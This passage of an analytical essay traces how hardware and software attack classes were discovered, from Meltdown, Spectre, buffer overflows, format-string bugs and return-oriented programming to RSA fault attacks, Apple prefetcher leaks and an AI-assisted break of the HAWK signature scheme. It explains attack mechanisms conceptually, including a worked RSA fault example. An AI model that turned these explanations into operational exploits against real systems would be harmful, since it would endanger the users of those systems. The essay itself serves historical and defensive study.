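Fogh went back to work on Meltdown in July 2017. On 28 July he published *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), which explains why he had thought the attack might work and how his attempt had failed.

He knew that the processor checks permissions while it translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones, and that its fastest cache can begin looking up data before the translation. He also knew the general method Intel's processors use to run instructions out of order, which the IBM engineer Robert Tomasulo published in 1967. If Intel followed that method closely, the processor would mark a forbidden read as an error and deal with it later. The attack would then work if four assumptions held: the processor continues after the forbidden read, the following instructions run before the error takes effect, those instructions can load data into the cache,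 and they receive the forbidden value.

Fogh could not test the first three assumptions separately, so he tested them together on one Intel processor. After a forbidden read, his program tried to load a known piece of its own memory. Reading that piece afterwards took about 71 clock cycles on average, compared with 286 when he left the load out. The load had therefore happened, although the processor had discarded it.

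To test the fourth assumption, Fogh made sure that the kernel memory held the number 4,096, which should have moved the load to a different place. The load didn't move, as though the value were zero, and he concluded that Intel's processors blanked out data that a program wasn't allowed to see.

That conclusion was wrong for Intel's processors in general. *Meltdown* (2018) reports that the attack works on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. Fogh later blamed his failure on oversimplifying the experiment. Horn saw zeros too, when the kernel data wasn't sufficiently cached. He also found that his attack stopped working if he used prefetch instructions after calling the kernel, and wrote that he had "no clue why". Fogh had used them this way, hoping to improve his chances.

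Even the people who succeeded didn't fully understand the conditions under which the attack worked. Horn's team believed the data had to be in the processor's fastest cache, but the Graz team's first successful test leaked data from a slower one. Fogh needed to vary the experiment more, which he had little time to do, and thinking harder probably would not have led him to the problem.

The failed test increased some researchers' doubts, but it also gave others a starting point. One evening in late November 2017, Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer then at the German company Cyberus Technology, discussed Fogh's post with friends in Dresden. He went home, tried the idea on his desktop computer and had evidence of the flaw by 2 a.m., though his first reaction was that it couldn't be true.

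In Rowhammer research, the 2014 finding that holding a memory row open caused no errors seems to have discouraged further tests for years. Fogh's readers were in a better position because he had listed his assumptions and shown that three of them held. He also warned that he had opened a "Pandora's box", since speculative execution continued past a forbidden read and left measurable traces. He already had unfinished work on something like Spectre and was sure it would succeed.

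### What an outsider did in one morning

The companies planned to announce the flaws in the second week of January 2018, but the public had several hints before then. Anyone could see the changes to Linux and Fogh's post. On 27 December Tom Lendacky, an AMD engineer, said publicly that AMD's processors didn't allow a program to reach data above its privilege level, even speculatively. On 2 January the British technology site The Register reported that Intel processors had a flaw that leaked kernel memory.

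The next day, according to Gruss's timeline, a programmer using the name @dougallj posted on Twitter at 8:32 that he could leak a secret bit from speculative execution. He published his code at 9:58, and at 11:01 he reported that he could read kernel memory. Another outsider, Erik Bosman, posted a video of a working demonstration that afternoon. The researchers gave up on the planned date and published both papers shortly before midnight.

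A skilled person with an ordinary computer could therefore get from a first leaked bit to kernel memory in two and a half hours. The full effort probably took longer, since the timeline shows only when @dougallj posted his results. Nobody knows how many other people tried that week and failed. @dougallj also knew from the start that the flaw existed, which part of the processor to examine and whose chips to test, while none of the original discoverers began with all of that information.

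Prescher's night in Dresden may be the better evidence of how little work the test took. Five weeks before the announcement, he needed only a few hours to do it, even though he was working from a post that reported failure.

Controlling another program's jumps took longer. Horn's first attempts succeeded less than 1% of the time. He and his colleagues then wrote a small test program and ran two copies on the same processor core. One copy tried to mislead the predictor, and the other measured how often this worked. The success rate rose above 99%, which gave them a reliable way to study the predictor.

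The researchers varied one thing at a time. With 25 jumps between a distinctive jump and the one they were measuring, the distinctive jump still affected how the processor handled the measured one, but with 26 it didn't. Moving the code around in memory showed that only the lowest 20 bits of each address affected the processor's record of past jumps. From many such results, they worked out how the processor updated that record. Intel hadn't published these details, so they were measuring a black box. The work took a great deal of patience but no laboratory, and Horn did some of his testing on a colleague's computer.

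### Would better reasoning have found them sooner?

A very good reader could probably have predicted the simplest form of Spectre from public documents. Intel's manuals stated that processors read data before determining whether they should, and that this data can remain in the cache. Yarom and Falkner had published a way to detect cached data. The remaining step was to let a secret determine which data the processor fetched, and a reader who thought of that would have had good reason to expect the attack to work. The jump-based form would still have required experiments like Horn's.

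Meltdown was harder to predict because its success depended on Fogh's fourth assumption. On most Intel processors the forbidden value reached later instructions, and on AMD processors it didn't. Someone reading the public documents could have identified this question but not answered it with confidence. Fogh, Gruss, Schwarz and Horn all knew a great deal about processors, yet each at some point thought the attack unlikely to work. A better reasoner might have given it a higher chance. More importantly, they might have noticed that a test would take a few evenings while the flaw, if real, would affect a large share of the world's computers, so even a small chance justified trying.

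People inside the companies could have answered the question without testing anything. Lendacky's statement was about AMD's design, and an Intel engineer with the right files could presumably have looked up how Intel handled the same case. Kocher told Scientific American that the chipmakers knew their processors in intimate detail, whereas he was "poking around without any inside knowledge". He blamed "a failure of thought and attention" across the whole industry, and suspected that many security experts would have seen the danger if they had looked closely at speculative execution. Spectre was difficult to spot partly because it cuts across several specialities, and people who knew one part of the problem often didn't know the others.

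Few people had much reason to look for flaws in processors. In *A CPU Researcher Explains Why It Took 22 Years to Discover Fundamental Chip Flaw* (2018), Fogh recalls that around 2000, flaws in ordinary software were so easy to find that hardly anyone bothered with processors. Researchers could take software apart and read it, but they couldn't see how a processor worked inside. The pay was also poor, with most rewards for reporting a flaw at about $1,000 by his estimate and no guarantee of finding one. Interest in processors grew as software became harder to break.

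Gruss counts four independent teams that found the flaws within six months, after many years in which nobody had found either one. No new instrument appeared in 2017 to explain the timing. Fogh thinks researchers were building on the same published work and so reached the same point. Horn lists the earlier work on jump prediction among his sources, which fits this explanation. Kocher thinks Fogh's post and the KAISER patch explain why several teams found Meltdown, but he regards the timing of his own discovery as a coincidence.

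The 22 years in that interview's title run from 1995, the date it gives for the first vulnerable Intel chips. One clever idea could not have saved all of that time, because someone in 1995 would have had to invent cache timing attacks as well as Spectre. By 2014 researchers had Flush+Reload and the 2013 work on the kernel, and a sharper reader might have saved about three years. Each earlier step was also an idea that somebody could test on an ordinary computer, so better reasoning might have shortened the whole sequence.

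It is less clear how far thinking alone could have led to Spectre and Meltdown, because the ideas often grew out of measurements. Hund, Willems and Holz learned from timing tests that processors do much of the work of a forbidden memory read before refusing it, and that result led others to ask how far the read goes. Without these experiments, someone trying to find Meltdown would have had to guess correctly several times in a row about a processor whose design Intel kept secret, whereas anyone with an ordinary Intel computer could have checked each guess before making the next.

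## How long were software flaws visible before anyone saw what they meant?

Intel kept its processor designs secret, but researchers could often read software for themselves. Many universities in the 1980s had the Unix source code, and researchers could crash a program at no expense. Yet people took roughly a decade or more after the underlying flaws appeared to recognise buffer-overflow attacks, format-string attacks and return-oriented programming. If discovery depended mostly on experiments, they should have recognised these attacks much sooner. They had the tools in each case but lacked either the idea or a reason to look for it, and it is often hard to tell which.

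### Buffer overflows

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a line of typed input. If the program doesn't check the input's length, a long line runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever comes next. On the stack, where a program keeps temporary data, that can include a return address, which is where the processor continues when the current piece of code finishes. An attacker who replaces this address can make the processor run instructions contained in the input.

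James P. Anderson's 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force described something close to this. *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) quotes the study's account of an operating system that copied data without properly checking the addresses, so that a user could overwrite part of the system and "seize control of the machine". The user in this example supplied a bad address, not too much data, so the blog goes a little too far in concluding that people understood stack overflows by 1972. But Anderson's study also mentions writing past the end of an array as a way to escape from a restricted programming language. Its readers could therefore have known that an unchecked write might give an attacker control of the whole machine.

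The programmers who created Unix at Bell Labs also knew about overflows, but mostly considered them a nuisance. In *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, their colleague McIlroy (2026) recalls that Dennis Ritchie once fed a line of a couple of thousand characters to all the standard programs. Many crashed, which seemed tolerable given the absurd input. In an email quoted in *Has this been discussed on-list?* (McVoy, 2022), McIlroy adds that the result surprised nobody and prompted nobody to fix the programs. In *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'*, McIlroy (2014) writes that the idea of turning ordinary bugs into security holes "was not a commonplace back then", even among the Unix programmers. He was recalling events from decades earlier, but his story is more believable because it hardly flatters his friends.

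On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected thousands of machines. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) explains that it spread partly through an overflow in fingerd, a service that answered remote questions about a computer's users. Fingerd read each request with a standard routine that couldn't limit the input's length. According to Spafford, experienced programmers knew about the problem with this routine and several others but kept using them.

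Bill Sommerfeld was visiting friends at MIT that night and heard only that the worm seemed to be getting in through fingerd. Sommerfeld (1995) recalls "a flash of insight" about how that might happen, and he soon had a harmless version of the attack working. He evidently knew enough about the stack already and, like the outsider who reproduced Meltdown in a morning, mainly needed to hear that a flaw existed and where to look.

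Ritchie's test had already produced the crashes, so a better tool would have made little difference. Someone who knew of those crashes and had read Anderson's study could have seen the danger years before the worm.

### Format-string flaws

C programs print text with a routine called printf, whose first input is a template. Percent signs in the template mark where printf should insert further values, and it fetches these without checking that the program supplied any. Programmers often pass text directly as the template, which works if the text contains no percent signs. But if the text comes from an attacker, it can make printf fetch values that the program never supplied. One directive, %n, makes printf store the number of characters printed so far at a memory address it takes from those values. An attacker can use this to change almost any part of the program's memory and take control.

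Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) ran into this flaw in an early fuzzing study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, about ten years before anyone published an attack. They write that the project began during a storm one night, when noise on a phone line put stray characters into one researcher's session and crashed his programs. The team wrote a random character generator called "fuzz" and tried it on 88 programs across seven versions of Unix. On the six versions they tested fully, between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung.

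One of the programs was csh, a shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands. A random string made csh look for an earlier command that didn't exist. csh then put the user's text into an error message and passed that message to printf as the template. The text contained a percent directive, so printf tried to read a number that wasn't there, and csh crashed.

The researchers worked out exactly why the shell failed, and called the flaw perhaps one of the most interesting errors they had found. They then wrote a second string by hand that made the shell print spaces almost endlessly. They recommended a simpler printing routine and filed the flaw under "interaction effects", but did not say it was a security problem.

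Elsewhere in the paper, Miller and colleagues warn that overflowing a buffer is a potential security hole, as the worm had just shown. A reviewer suggested using random testing to find more holes, and they listed this as future work. They knew about the flaw and its cause and were interested in security, but they seem not to have asked what else a user could put in the template.

According to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a later account of the project, the team published its tools, inputs, results and suggested fixes, so anyone could have asked what the flaws meant. Hayman (1990), in *Reliability of Unix utilities*, recommended the project's paper to all Unix programmers when it appeared in Communications of the ACM in December 1990.

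In *fuzz revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) repeated the study and still found significant failure rates, but they couldn't crash any of the network services they tested. By then WU-FTPD, a widely used file-transfer server, probably already contained the format-string flaw that later made this kind of attack famous. *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, a guide to the technique, reports that the flaw was more than six years old in 2000. WU-FTPD may not have been among the services tested, and even if it was, random characters might not have reached the flaw.

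In *FormatGuard*, Cowan, Barringer and colleagues credit the first known recognition of the danger to Tymm Twillman, who noticed it while reading the source code of another file-transfer server, ProFTPD. On 20 September 1999 he published *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6*, which demonstrated an attack that overwrote the server's record of which user was logged in. He noted that many other attacks were possible, but his post was about a single program, and most people didn't yet see a general problem.

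That changed on 23 June 2000, when someone posted an attack on WU-FTPD. According to *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition*, the attack instantly put tens of thousands of computers at risk. Cowan and colleagues describe a "sudden realization" that using hostile text as a template is unsafe.

After that, people found the flaws quickly. Searching source code for calls to a single logging function turned up serious examples in one evening. *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities* reports that experts had identified the flaw in dozens of widely used, security-critical systems within about a year.

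Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) credits the original fuzzing study with discovering format-string vulnerabilities. The study did find the flaw, but people didn't realize that attackers could exploit it. They missed this even though the flaw, unlike a Spectre leak, caused a crash that the tests detected.

A good reader in 1990 could have worked out the format-string attack from the fuzzing paper and a description of printf. The C standard included %n, which makes printf write to memory, though the standard was so new that some of the tested systems may not have supported it. The documents described every step, and a short test program could have confirmed the idea. Rowhammer, by contrast, depended on a number that nobody had published. The csh crash stands out in hindsight, but the paper listed eight kinds of cause, including race conditions and faulty error handling, and a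 reader would have had to consider whether an attacker could use each one.

### Return-oriented programming

One defence against overflows lets a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both, so the processor won't run anything that arrives as data. Return-oriented programming gets around this defence by using code already in memory. The attacker fills the stack with a list of return addresses, each pointing to two or three instructions that end in a "return". Every return sends the processor to the next address on the list. Each group of instructions does very little, but a long enough list can make the program carry out any computation.

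Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, built the attack for Intel's x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length and have no markers between them. He compares x86 code to English without spaces or punctuation, where a reader who starts in the wrong place can find "dress" inside "address". Similarly, a processor that starts partway through an instruction can execute a different but valid one. Common software therefore contains many unintended instruction sequences that an attacker can use.

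Most of the parts of return-oriented programming were old. In *Insecure hardware*, a Usenet discussion of the Morris worm, Rahul Dhesi argued that even with code and data kept apart, the same loophole could be used in some other way, since the stack holds both data and return addresses. Another participant replied that separation would have helped, but might not have made a similar attack impossible. Shacham (2008), in *Return Oriented Programming*, lists later forerunners. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer showed how to redirect a program into functions it had already loaded. In 1999 dark spyrit used unintended instructions, and in 2001 Nergal chained several functions together. Sebastian Krahmer came closest, with a tool that searched for short code fragments and used them to pass values to existing functions.

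These attacks still relied on whole functions. People thought the attacks could only run one function after another, without branching, and that removing the most dangerous functions would weaken them further. Shacham says this belief is why the defence seemed worth deploying. He showed that an attacker didn't need to call functions at all.

Shacham used a new program that searches backwards from every "return" in a file for valid instructions. It found thousands of usable sequences in a standard library that nearly every Unix program loads. He couldn't have been sure of this beforehand, so the search counts as an experiment. But he had good reason to expect success, because almost any string of bytes makes valid x86 instructions. Anyone could copy the library, and someone with the same idea could have written a similar search program years earlier.

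Even Shacham may not have seen at first how general the attack was. In his 2007 paper, he described the peculiarities of x86 as essential to his technique, but *Return-Oriented Programming*, the later full account, extends the technique to SPARC, a very different design whose instructions all have the same length.

Return-oriented programming is arguably a variant of Solar Designer's attack, since both redirect a program into its own code. Shacham subtitled his paper "Return-into-libc without Function Calls". If so, the attack improved gradually over ten years, and no single idea was missing for all of that time.

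### Missing ideas or missing motives?

A long delay doesn't prove that nobody could think of the attack, because few people may have had a reason to try. Losh (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, recalls that before the worm, overflows mattered only if they crashed something. His operating systems class taught students to check for errors in the kernel, where a crash was serious, and to let ordinary programs fail. Paul Winalski adds, in the same discussion, that computers were slow and had little memory, so checking for unlikely input seemed wasteful. Losh also mentions "classic papers" that people ignored until 1988.

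Looking at people who did have a motive helps separate motive from insight, and for overflows it favours the motive explanation. The Air Force worried about hostile users, and the study it paid for described such attacks in 1972. Ritchie and his colleagues had much less reason to think about attackers. But McIlroy's recollection suggests the idea was also unfamiliar to some of the people best able to use it. Shostack + Friends Blog offers a third explanation, secrecy. It credits a later open description of the technique, by a writer called Aleph One, with prompting defences in compilers and operating systems.

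Format-string flaws are better evidence that attackers were missing an idea. Attackers in the 1990s were already breaking into servers through overflows, which Cowan, Wagle and colleagues call the vulnerability of the decade in *Buffer Overflows*. Because overflows were plentiful, attackers had less need for a new method, but an easily found flaw that gave full control of a popular server would still have been valuable. Nothing obvious changed in 1999 or 2000 to make such a flaw more valuable. The fuzzing team also said nothing about such an attack, which suggests the same explanation, though its members studied reliability and weren't trying to break in.

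Attackers had little need for return-oriented programming at first, which probably explains much of the delay. Until the defence became common, they could supply their own code, and Intel and AMD had only recently added support for the defence to their processors when Shacham published. But the people deploying the defence had good reason to check whether attackers could get around it, and Krahmer had tried to, stopping one step short of return-oriented programming. A sharper reader might have found the technique a few years earlier, but probably not as early as 1997.

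The record also shows only when people published, and attackers have good reason to keep quiet. Cowan, Barringer and colleagues report that after Twillman's post, others wrote format-string attacks and didn't release them immediately. VNU Net's *Format string bugs become a problem* quotes Ivan Arce, president of the security company Core SDI, as saying in 2000 that people had known of these bugs "for quite some time". He may have meant only since the previous year. If he meant longer, some people had the idea in the 1990s, though it was missing from public discussion for the whole decade.

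## Which attack classes were worked out on paper first?

The people who discovered format-string attacks and return-oriented programming had real programs they could read and run. In a few other cases, researchers described an attack before anyone had carried it out. The clearest example is an attack on RSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages. Three researchers at the American company Bellcore derived it in 1996 with a few lines of algebra, and laboratory results followed about six years later.

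### How one wrong signature reveals a key

An RSA key begins with two large prime numbers, p and q, which the owner keeps secret. Their product, N, is public. Anyone who could split N into p and q could forge the owner's signature, so RSA is safe only while splitting N takes too long to be practical. To sign a message, written as a number x, the owner raises x to a secret power d and divides by N. The remainder is the signature. Anyone else can check the signature by raising it to a public power e and dividing by N. If the signature is genuine, the remainder is x.

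These numbers are hundreds of digits long, so most software saves time by calculating the signature's remainders after division by p and by q separately, then combining them with the Chinese remainder theorem. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) put the speed-up at a factor of four in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, the journal version of their work.

Suppose the computer makes a mistake only in the p half. The combined signature is wrong, but it still leaves the right remainder when divided by q. The difference between the right and wrong signatures is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, so the largest number that divides both that difference and N, their greatest common divisor, is q. A computer can find a greatest common divisor almost instantly, even for numbers far too large to factor.

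For example, let p be 5 and q be 11, so N is 55, and let the public power be 3 and the secret power 27. To sign the message 2, the computer finds the remainders when 2 to the power 27 is divided by 5 and by 11, which are 3 and 7. The only number below 55 that leaves both remainders is 18, so 18 is the signature. As a check, 18 cubed is 5,832, which leaves the message, 2, when divided by 55.

If one bit flips and the first half comes out as 1 instead of 3, the computer issues 51 as the signature, because 51 leaves remainders of 1 and 7 when divided by 5 and 11. The correct and faulty signatures differ by 33, and the greatest common divisor of 33 and 55 is 11, which is q. The attacker then divides 55 by 11 to get p.

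The mathematician Arjen Lenstra soon noticed that the attacker doesn't need the correct signature. Cubing the faulty signature, 51, and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 46, where a valid signature would have left 2. The difference is 44, and the greatest common divisor of 44 and 55 is again 11. The reference list of Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997), *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*, dates Lenstra's memo to 28 September 1996.

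The attack works however the hardware fails and with an error of any kind or size, as long as the error affects only one of the two halves. Unlike Rowhammer, it doesn't depend on a number that someone first has to measure.

Boneh and colleagues also found an attack on RSA software that doesn't use the shortcut. This attack depends more on how the hardware fails, because it assumes that exactly one bit flips, in one particular temporary value, at a random moment in the calculation. It also needs roughly as many faulty signatures as N has bits, or about 1,000 for the keys of the time. Their research on faults began with this weaker attack.

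The idea of attacking RSA through hardware faults could probably have come earlier. RSA dates from 1977, the Chinese remainder theorem is many centuries old, and a US government standard had already suggested that hardware faults might compromise a security device. But it seems no one had asked exactly what a wrong answer reveals. Paul Kocher, who later led the Spectre paper, had already shown that the time a computer spends on RSA calculations can reveal the key, which gave people a reason to look for weaknesses outside the mathematics. Few people may have had much motive before then, since the attack matters most for devices such as smartcards, where the person holding the device might want to extract its secret key.

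### Six years to the laboratory

In the abstract of *On the Importance of Checking Computations*, released in October 1996, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton call their work "a theoretical model". They couldn't work out from algebra how often real devices make a mistake the attack could use, or whether an attacker could cause one. They suspected that attacking smartcards would cost more than it was worth, because most cards had sensors to detect tampering. Even in the 2001 journal version, they wrote that they knew of no published physical experiments.

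Other theorists worked out more fault attacks before anyone had published a demonstration of the first one. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir devised attacks on DES, then the standard American cipher, and some of their techniques could recover the key of a cipher whose design the attacker didn't know. Others extended the idea to more signature schemes.

Aumüller, Bier and colleagues (2002) reported "concrete results" and practical countermeasures in *Fault Attacks on RSA with CRT*, presented that August at a workshop on cryptographic hardware in California. CRT is the Chinese remainder theorem. Someone may have succeeded earlier in private, since card manufacturers had good reason to try such attacks and little reason to publish.

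Boneh and colleagues had also described a web server that occasionally miscalculates and so reveals its key to whoever has connected to it, without the attacker having to cause the error. *Beware of RSA Fault Attacks* (2022) cites a study of this case by Sullivan, Sippe and Wustrow, published 26 years after the prediction. They examined how transient errors had exposed the keys of secure internet connections.

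The experiments showed how practical the attack was, but the reasoning could be verified without them. The simplest defence is for the device to check each signature before releasing it, and programmers could have added that check in 1996 based on the algebra alone.

### Reading about processors before anyone builds them

Predicting how a processor will leak is harder, because manufacturers leave most of the design undocumented. But computer architects often publish an idea years before it reaches a product. For *Opening Pandora's Box* (2021), Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues read through that literature and worked out what each proposed optimisation would reveal about a program's data. They expected manufacturers to adopt stranger designs, many of them from published papers, as the gains from shrinking transistors ran out.

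"Opening Pandora's Box" examines seven kinds of processor optimisation that would leak data people had considered safe. For each, it gives a short function that takes everything the optimisation depends on and returns the outcomes an attacker could tell apart. A simple example is a multiplier that skips the work if either number is zero. It has two possible outcomes, fast and slow, so each multiplication reveals at most one bit. An attacker who supplies one nonzero number can tell from the timing whether the other, secret number is zero.

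Another of the seven is the "silent store", in which the processor can save time by skipping a write if the memory already holds the value being written. An attacker who can choose what to write can therefore test guesses about what was there before. The researchers applied this to a program for AES, the most widely used cipher, that leaves eight 16-bit intermediate values in memory after encryption. An attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses for each value, or 524,288 in all, to work out the key.

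Processors are very good at hiding small delays, so it wasn't obvious that anyone could measure a single skipped write. The researchers had no chip with silent stores, so they added the feature to a software simulation of a processor. They also had to find a way to magnify the delay, and they added the instructions for this to the victim's code by hand. In the simulation, a correct guess then changed the running time by more than 100 clock cycles. The leak followed from the published design, but the researchers couldn't be sure it was large enough to use until they ran the simulation.

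Their most serious prediction was about prefetchers, which load data into the cache before a program requests it. An ordinary prefetcher uses only the addresses a program has been accessing to predict which ones it will access next. Some proposed designs also use the data stored at those addresses to help predict this. One such design, which Intel had recently patented, handles programs that look up a number in one list, use it as a position in a second list, and use the number found there as a position in a third.

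The prefetcher has no record of where the lists end. If an attacker leaves a chosen number just past the end of the first list, the prefetcher can follow it to a secret elsewhere in memory and then use the secret as a position in the third list. This leaves a trace in the cache, as Spectre does, but involves no discarded instructions, so defences against Spectre wouldn't stop it. The written descriptions also showed that a design with only two lists would expose just a few values beyond the end of the first list.

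Since the researchers had no hardware with this prefetcher either, they checked the assumptions one at a time. They confirmed that the Linux feature for running untrusted code inside the kernel would accept the kind of program the attack needed. They argued from the published design that the prefetcher would respond to it as predicted.

### What Apple's chips turned out to contain

Within about a year, some of the same researchers found a prefetcher of this general kind in a commercial processor. Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues (*Augury*, 2022) had two leads, the published designs and a remark by the technology journalist Andrei Frumusanu that Apple's A14 chip might follow pointers in advance. A pointer is a stored value that gives the address of something else in memory.

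The researchers wrote a test that visited the same scattered addresses in two ways. One version calculated each address as it went, and the other read the addresses from a list of pointers. Both ran the same instructions, yet on Apple's M1 the version with the list was three to eight times faster for medium and long lists. The researchers then stopped partway through a list and found that the chip had already fetched the data at pointers the program had never reached. They ran similar tests on more than 50 machines with Intel and AMD processors and found no sign of this prefetching.

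The M1's prefetcher was much less dangerous than the one in the 2021 prediction. It follows a single pointer and stops, so it can reveal only values that look like valid addresses. The researchers called it nearly the worst case for an attacker. The most serious prediction had relied on designs that use a stored number as a position in another list, and the researchers found no sign of these. They also found quirks that no published design would have suggested. For example, the prefetcher doesn't follow pointers in the first 128 bytes after certain boundaries in memory, for reasons they couldn't explain.

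They also wrongly thought the prefetcher switched on only when a program stepped through a list of pointers and followed at least three of them, which carefully written cryptographic software rarely does. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment, removing one condition at a time, and found that neither was necessary. A single read was enough, because the prefetcher examined everything that arrived in the cache with the requested data and followed any value that looked like a pointer.

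This put at risk a standard defence in cryptography, "constant-time" code, in which neither the running time nor the addresses the program uses depend on secrets. Chen and colleagues chose inputs that would mix with a secret key to produce something like a pointer only if their guess about part of the key was right. They could then check the guess from the prefetcher's response. They extracted keys from four constant-time programs, two of which implemented new schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

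An Apple patent helped the researchers understand a puzzling result. The prefetcher usually ignored a pointer it had followed recently, even after the data had left the cache. The patent describes a filter that stores recent pointers and suggests a size of 128 or 256 entries. The researchers tested this by giving the chip other pointers before repeating the original, and it reliably followed the original again after about 128 others. They got the hypothesis from the patent but needed the measurement to show that Apple had built the filter and roughly how large it was.

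Chen and colleagues also found a similar prefetcher in Intel's 13th-generation processors, though it was more selective and their attack didn't work on it. *Augury* had suggested that a prefetcher might leak data even when the value it tried to follow wasn't a valid pointer. According to the *GoFetch* website, follow-up work in December 2024 demonstrated such leaks using Intel's prefetcher.

The other predictions from 2021 have a mixed record. When the study appeared, processors on the market already used limited forms of two of the seven optimisations, simplified arithmetic and data compression, and researchers had already attacked them. A third, value prediction, has appeared since. It lets a processor guess what a read from memory will return and carry on before the answer arrives. *FLOP* (Kim, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) found it in recent Apple processors and used it to break their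 security. The attack exploits wrong guesses, much as Spectre does, whereas the 2021 study warned mainly that timing could reveal whether a guess was right.

Silent stores are a partial case. Outside analysis had suggested that some Intel chips have a limited form of them, but the 2021 attack ran only in simulation. The study did not demonstrate attacks on the remaining two techniques, which are reusing earlier results and compressing the processor's registers, its smallest and fastest storage.

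*Testing side-channel security of cryptographic implementations against future microarchitectures* (2024) calls the 2021 descriptions informal and often incomplete, but builds on them to create a tool that checks existing cryptographic software against possible future processors. The tool found silent-store leaks in libsodium, a widely used cryptographic library.

Researchers could therefore learn from reading which kinds of hardware to look for and why they would matter, but not which of the designs a manufacturer had chosen or what would activate it. For two years, researchers believed the wrong activation rule for Apple's prefetcher, which made it look fairly harmless until further measurements corrected the mistake.

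### Attack programs from a formal model

Computers can also do some of this reasoning. In February 2018, about six weeks after Spectre and Meltdown became public, *MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime* (Trippel, Lustig and Martonosi, 2018) described a tool that produces attack programs from a formal model of a processor. The researchers developed it under the name CheckMate.

The user describes the processor to the tool as a set of rules about the stages each instruction passes through and which events must come before others. The user also supplies a pattern of events that would amount to a leak, such as data leaving the cache and then reappearing because of something the victim did, and sets a maximum program length. To cover Spectre and Meltdown, the researchers added rules for attacker and victim processes, memory permissions, caches and predictions.

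The tool represents each way a short program could run as a graph, where an arrow from one event to another means the first happens before the second. If the arrows form a loop, some event would have to happen before itself, so that run is impossible. A general-purpose solver searches the combinations of instructions and orderings for possible runs that contain the pattern. The tool then outputs what the researchers call "security litmus tests", very short programs that reduce an attack to its essentials. A person still has to turn a test into a working attack.

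The tool produced programs that represent Meltdown and Spectre, along with two that nobody had published. The two new ones depend on how processor cores keep their caches consistent. When one core is about to write to some data, it tells the other cores to drop their copies. The model showed that a core can send this message for a write it later discards, so an attacker on another core can learn about the write by noticing that a copy is gone. The researchers turned one of the two, SpectrePrime, into a real program. Over 100 runs, it recovered data with 99.95% accuracy, compared with 97.9% for the original Spectre on the same hardware.

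The search is closer to calculation than to experiment, because the rules already determine every answer, but someone has to choose the rules. By February 2018 everybody in the field knew that a useful model had to include predictions, permissions and caches together. A year earlier, hardly anyone would have included all three, and without them the solver could not have found Spectre. The two new attacks are variants of Meltdown and Spectre. The tool was good at finding consequences that people had overlooked in a model they already had, but the run on real hardware was still needed to show that the model was right about this chip.

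### A signature scheme with nothing hidden

In pure mathematics, the written description can be the whole system. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and its designers published every detail so that others could try to break it. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours. The work cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model.

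HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The same lattice can appear in very different forms, and HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find the transformation between two of them. Some lattices have extra symmetries, which are ways of moving the whole grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice would have a way to attack the scheme. They hadn't settled whether finding one was feasible, but Mythos found one.

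Recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, is now expected to take 2<sup>38</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>64</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, much as Fogh and Gruss had dismissed Meltdown. Another kept working on it and found a way to make it work.

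The model used computation as well as reasoning to find the attack. It had access to published papers, the programming language Python and the mathematics package Sage. Anthropic says that the attack came after an extensive literature review and "substantial mathematical reasoning and computational experiments". The model then wrote a program to test the whole attack. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 60 hours was spent on reasoning and how much on computing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released program should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on a server with 96 processor cores, so many people could run the final test on a rented machine.

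These trials count as experiments, but unlike hammering a memory chip, they could not have revealed a new fact about the physical world. Each one worked out a consequence of definitions that HAWK's designers had already published. The trials caught mistakes and let the model continue without proving everything as it went.

Anthropic's other main result from the same project shows how much being able to run an attack helps in checking it. Mythos improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Nobody can run this attack, because the victim would have to encrypt an impossibly large number of messages chosen by the attacker. The model developed it in about a week, but two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct.

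The HAWK attack is a narrower discovery than the one on RSA, because it applies to one scheme and earlier work had already pointed to symmetries as a possible weakness. But it is strong evidence that the limiting factor was the idea, since experts didn't have to wait for equipment and had everything else they needed to find the attack for at least two years.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

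In all these cases, reasoning established more when people had a more accurate model of the system. HAWK's specification is exact, so a correct argument about it is conclusive. CheckMate's processor models leave out a great deal, so the researchers had to run SpectrePrime to be sure it worked. The 2021 study accurately modeled designs from published papers, but its researchers didn't know which of those designs manufacturers would use.

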